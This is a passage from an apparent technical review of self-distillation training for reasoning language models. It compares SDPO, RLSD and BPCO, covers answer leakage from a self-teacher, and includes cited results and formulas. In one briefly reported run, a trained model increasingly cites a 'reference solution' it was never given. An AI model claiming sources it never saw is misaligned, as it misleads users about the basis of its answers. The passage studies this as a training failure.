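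Deleting the line that first stated the answer, typically 1.4% of the text, raised accuracy from 64.2% to 88.8%. The trained model had apparently learned to state an answer before working it out. Unlike the SDPO-trained models, it wrote longer solutions at test time than the model trained on unaided solutions, and it more often ran out of space before finishing. Lower accuracy therefore doesn't always come with shorter solutions.

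When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the result first, the trained model scored 90.7%, recovering almost three quarters of the loss. Two more neutral ways of showing the answer gave 93.7% and 94.3%. Most of the harm therefore came from asking the model to argue towards the answer.

Across eight models, the drop in MATH500 score ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. It correlated at 0.96 with how much the visible answer raised the answer-first rate, which a developer can measure before training. Training on programs written with a reference solution in view lowered scores on two programming tests by 9 to 10 points, but training on the mathematics solutions had no clear effect on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science.

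### Showing the self-teacher less

One remedy is to give the self-teacher less information. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, removing the thinking part of the solution reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. Prompting the model to express doubt helped less. When the prompt asked it to solve the problem from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible, its answers grew from 1,873 to 3,098 tokens and contained 31 doubt words instead of 9, but training on predictions made with this prompt still caused a large loss in performance.

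A self-teacher can be more effective when it sees no solution at all. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) trained three Qwen3 models with a method related to SDPO that uses a worked solution as the feedback. The gains were largest when the self-teacher used thinking mode and the student did not. Students did better still when the self-teacher saw only the problem, by 1.4 points at 1.7B, 15.2 at 4B and 8.6 at 8B, although the 1.7B difference could be due to chance. The student was mainly learning to reason as the same model does in thinking mode, and showing the self-teacher the solution hindered this.

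Qiu and Agarwal also found that a self-teacher shown a solution could reach the right result without finding where the student had gone wrong. With the solution, it solved 41% to 64% of problems that it almost never solved alone. But when asked whether a partial solution was correct so far, it recognised at most 25.5% of those that contained an error.

A model can get worse even when less of the solution is shown. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared showing a full solution, the final answer alone, and the solution to an unrelated problem. OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse with all three.

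*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, describes methods that filter the self-teacher's influence. Purified OPSD shows a second self-teacher the answer without the problem, treats its predictions as the effect of knowing the answer, and removes that effect from the training signal. Another method replaces the solution with a list of criteria for a good answer, which keeps the student's answers varied but improves accuracy only slightly. DemoPSD discards the self-teacher's predictions wherever they differ too much from the student's. This should protect some expressions of doubt, which are among the places where the two disagree most.

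### Letting the answer set only the size of an update

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, argue that filtering can't solve the problem, because the student is trying to match predictions that depend on something it can't see. Suppose that half the reference solutions to a type of problem begin with algebra and half with a diagram. A self-teacher gives a 90% chance to whichever opening it has just read. The student doesn't know which one that was, so the best it can do is give each opening 50%. The KL divergence is then still

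0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37,

and no amount of training can remove it. Yang and colleagues prove that the loss always contains such a remainder, equal to the information that the hidden text carries about the next token. The remainder doesn't affect the average update, but each single update still pulls towards one particular solution. They argue that these pulls accumulate and teach the model to guess at the hidden text. In their run with worked solutions, accuracy peaked within 20 steps and then fell, while the model increasingly cited a "reference solution" that it had never been given. Penaloza and colleagues had found no comparable rise with their own hints and method.

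Their alternative, RLSD, keeps the reward in charge of whether each token becomes more or less likely. The hidden answer h changes only by how much. If A is the GRPO advantage of the whole answer, token yₜ gets

Aₜ = A · [1 − λ + λ · clip(wₜ, 0.8, 1.2)].

For a right answer, wₜ is the token's probability when the model sees h divided by its probability when the model doesn't. For a wrong answer, wₜ is the inverse of that ratio, so tokens that h makes less likely receive more of the penalty.

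In the earlier SDPO example, the student gave the faulty plus sign a probability of 0.95 and the self-teacher gave it 0.10. Because the program was wrong, wₜ is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, which clipping reduces to 1.2. With λ at its starting value of 0.5, the multiplier is 1.1. The plus sign's advantage changes from −0.25 to −0.275, compared with −2.25 under SDPO. The advantage of a neutral word such as `def` stays close to −0.25.

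Yang and colleagues trained an 8B model on questions with images, using only the final answer as h. Its average over five tests was 51.5% before training, 53.9% after GRPO, 52.7% after SDPO and 56.2% after RLSD. RLSD's lead is surprisingly large for such a small adjustment. The multiplier stays between 0.9 and 1.1, and λ falls to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps, after which the method is plain GRPO. The results table gives one score per method, so it doesn't show how much the scores vary between runs.

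The paper's no-leakage theorem, which states that the hidden answer can't affect the direction of an update, holds only for each token taken separately. The answer affects the size of a positive multiplier on each token, and a positive multiplier never turns a reward into a penalty. But the whole update is the sum of all the tokens' pulls on the weights, and the answer can change the direction of that sum. If two tokens pull in different directions and the trainer multiplies one pull by 1.1 and the other by 0.9, their sum points in a new direction.

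The theorem also relies on tokens with zero probability under the student never appearing in training, but every token has a nonzero probability, so this excludes none of them. The firm guarantee is that the hidden answer's influence stays small.

That influence could still discourage the model from expressing doubt. If knowing the answer makes "Wait" less likely, RLSD gives the word less credit in right answers and penalizes it more in wrong ones. With RLSD, as with GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails, so RLSD loses a main advantage of text feedback.

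### Giving the answer only to the value estimator

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (BPCO; Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) keeps the hidden answer further from the policy. Like PPO, it trains with a second model that predicts the final score from a partial answer. This *value estimator* is usually called a critic, but it doesn't write critiques. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the final score minus the estimator's prediction just before that token. That prediction can't depend on which token comes next, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, even if the estimator has read the correct answer. BPCO also uses some of the estimator's later predictions, so the estimator's errors can still bias training.

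With 1,460 training problems, showing the estimator the correct answers sped up learning, but performance on AIME 2025 peaked earlier and then declined. With about 40,300 problems, showing the answers improved both learning speed and AIME results. On a writing task scored against a list of criteria, showing the estimator the criteria made its predictions more accurate but didn't improve the policy. Like RLSD, the method depends on the policy sometimes succeeding. If the policy never solves a question, a good estimator predicts a score near 0, so the advantages are also near 0.

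### How far this applies to critiques and error messages

None of these experiments tested critiques of failed mathematics solutions, so applying their results to critiques requires some inference. Critiques usually reveal less than the full solutions that did the most damage. Song and colleagues limited theirs to 200 words, which is shorter than the 640-token write-up that left most of the DeepSeek model's doubt in place. But training with that write-up still lowered accuracy, and Lee and colleagues' results show that even a bare answer can do harm if the prompt asks the model to justify it. A critique that ends with the correct answer and asks for a revision is close to such a prompt.

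In the closest test, Lee and colleagues revealed the answer only for problems the model had failed, as many feedback methods do. Adding the solutions obtained this way to the training set still lowered the score by 4.0 points.

However, training on revised attempts improved first answers in mathematics in studies by Song and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not built to write long, self-questioning solutions, so there was less expressed doubt for training to remove than in the DeepSeek model. Their results may not carry over to models that rely on such solutions. A critique can also show where the mistake is, information that Qiu and Agarwal's self-teacher lacked.

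A plain error message gives the model a reason to doubt its work without giving it an answer to justify. A test report that states the expected output reveals more, and Lee and colleagues found that a reference program can do clear damage. SDPO's losses on new programming problems don't show that error messages are harmful, because the self-teacher usually read a correct program when one of the attempts had passed.

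Kim and colleagues also argue in the companion paper that outside observations, such as a tool result that contradicts the model's reasoning, can reveal errors the model would otherwise have to detect on its own. The argument is theoretical and applies only if those observations are still available after training. A coding agent that can run its programs may express less doubt in its reasoning with little harm, but a model that received error messages only in training will have to detect its mistakes without them.
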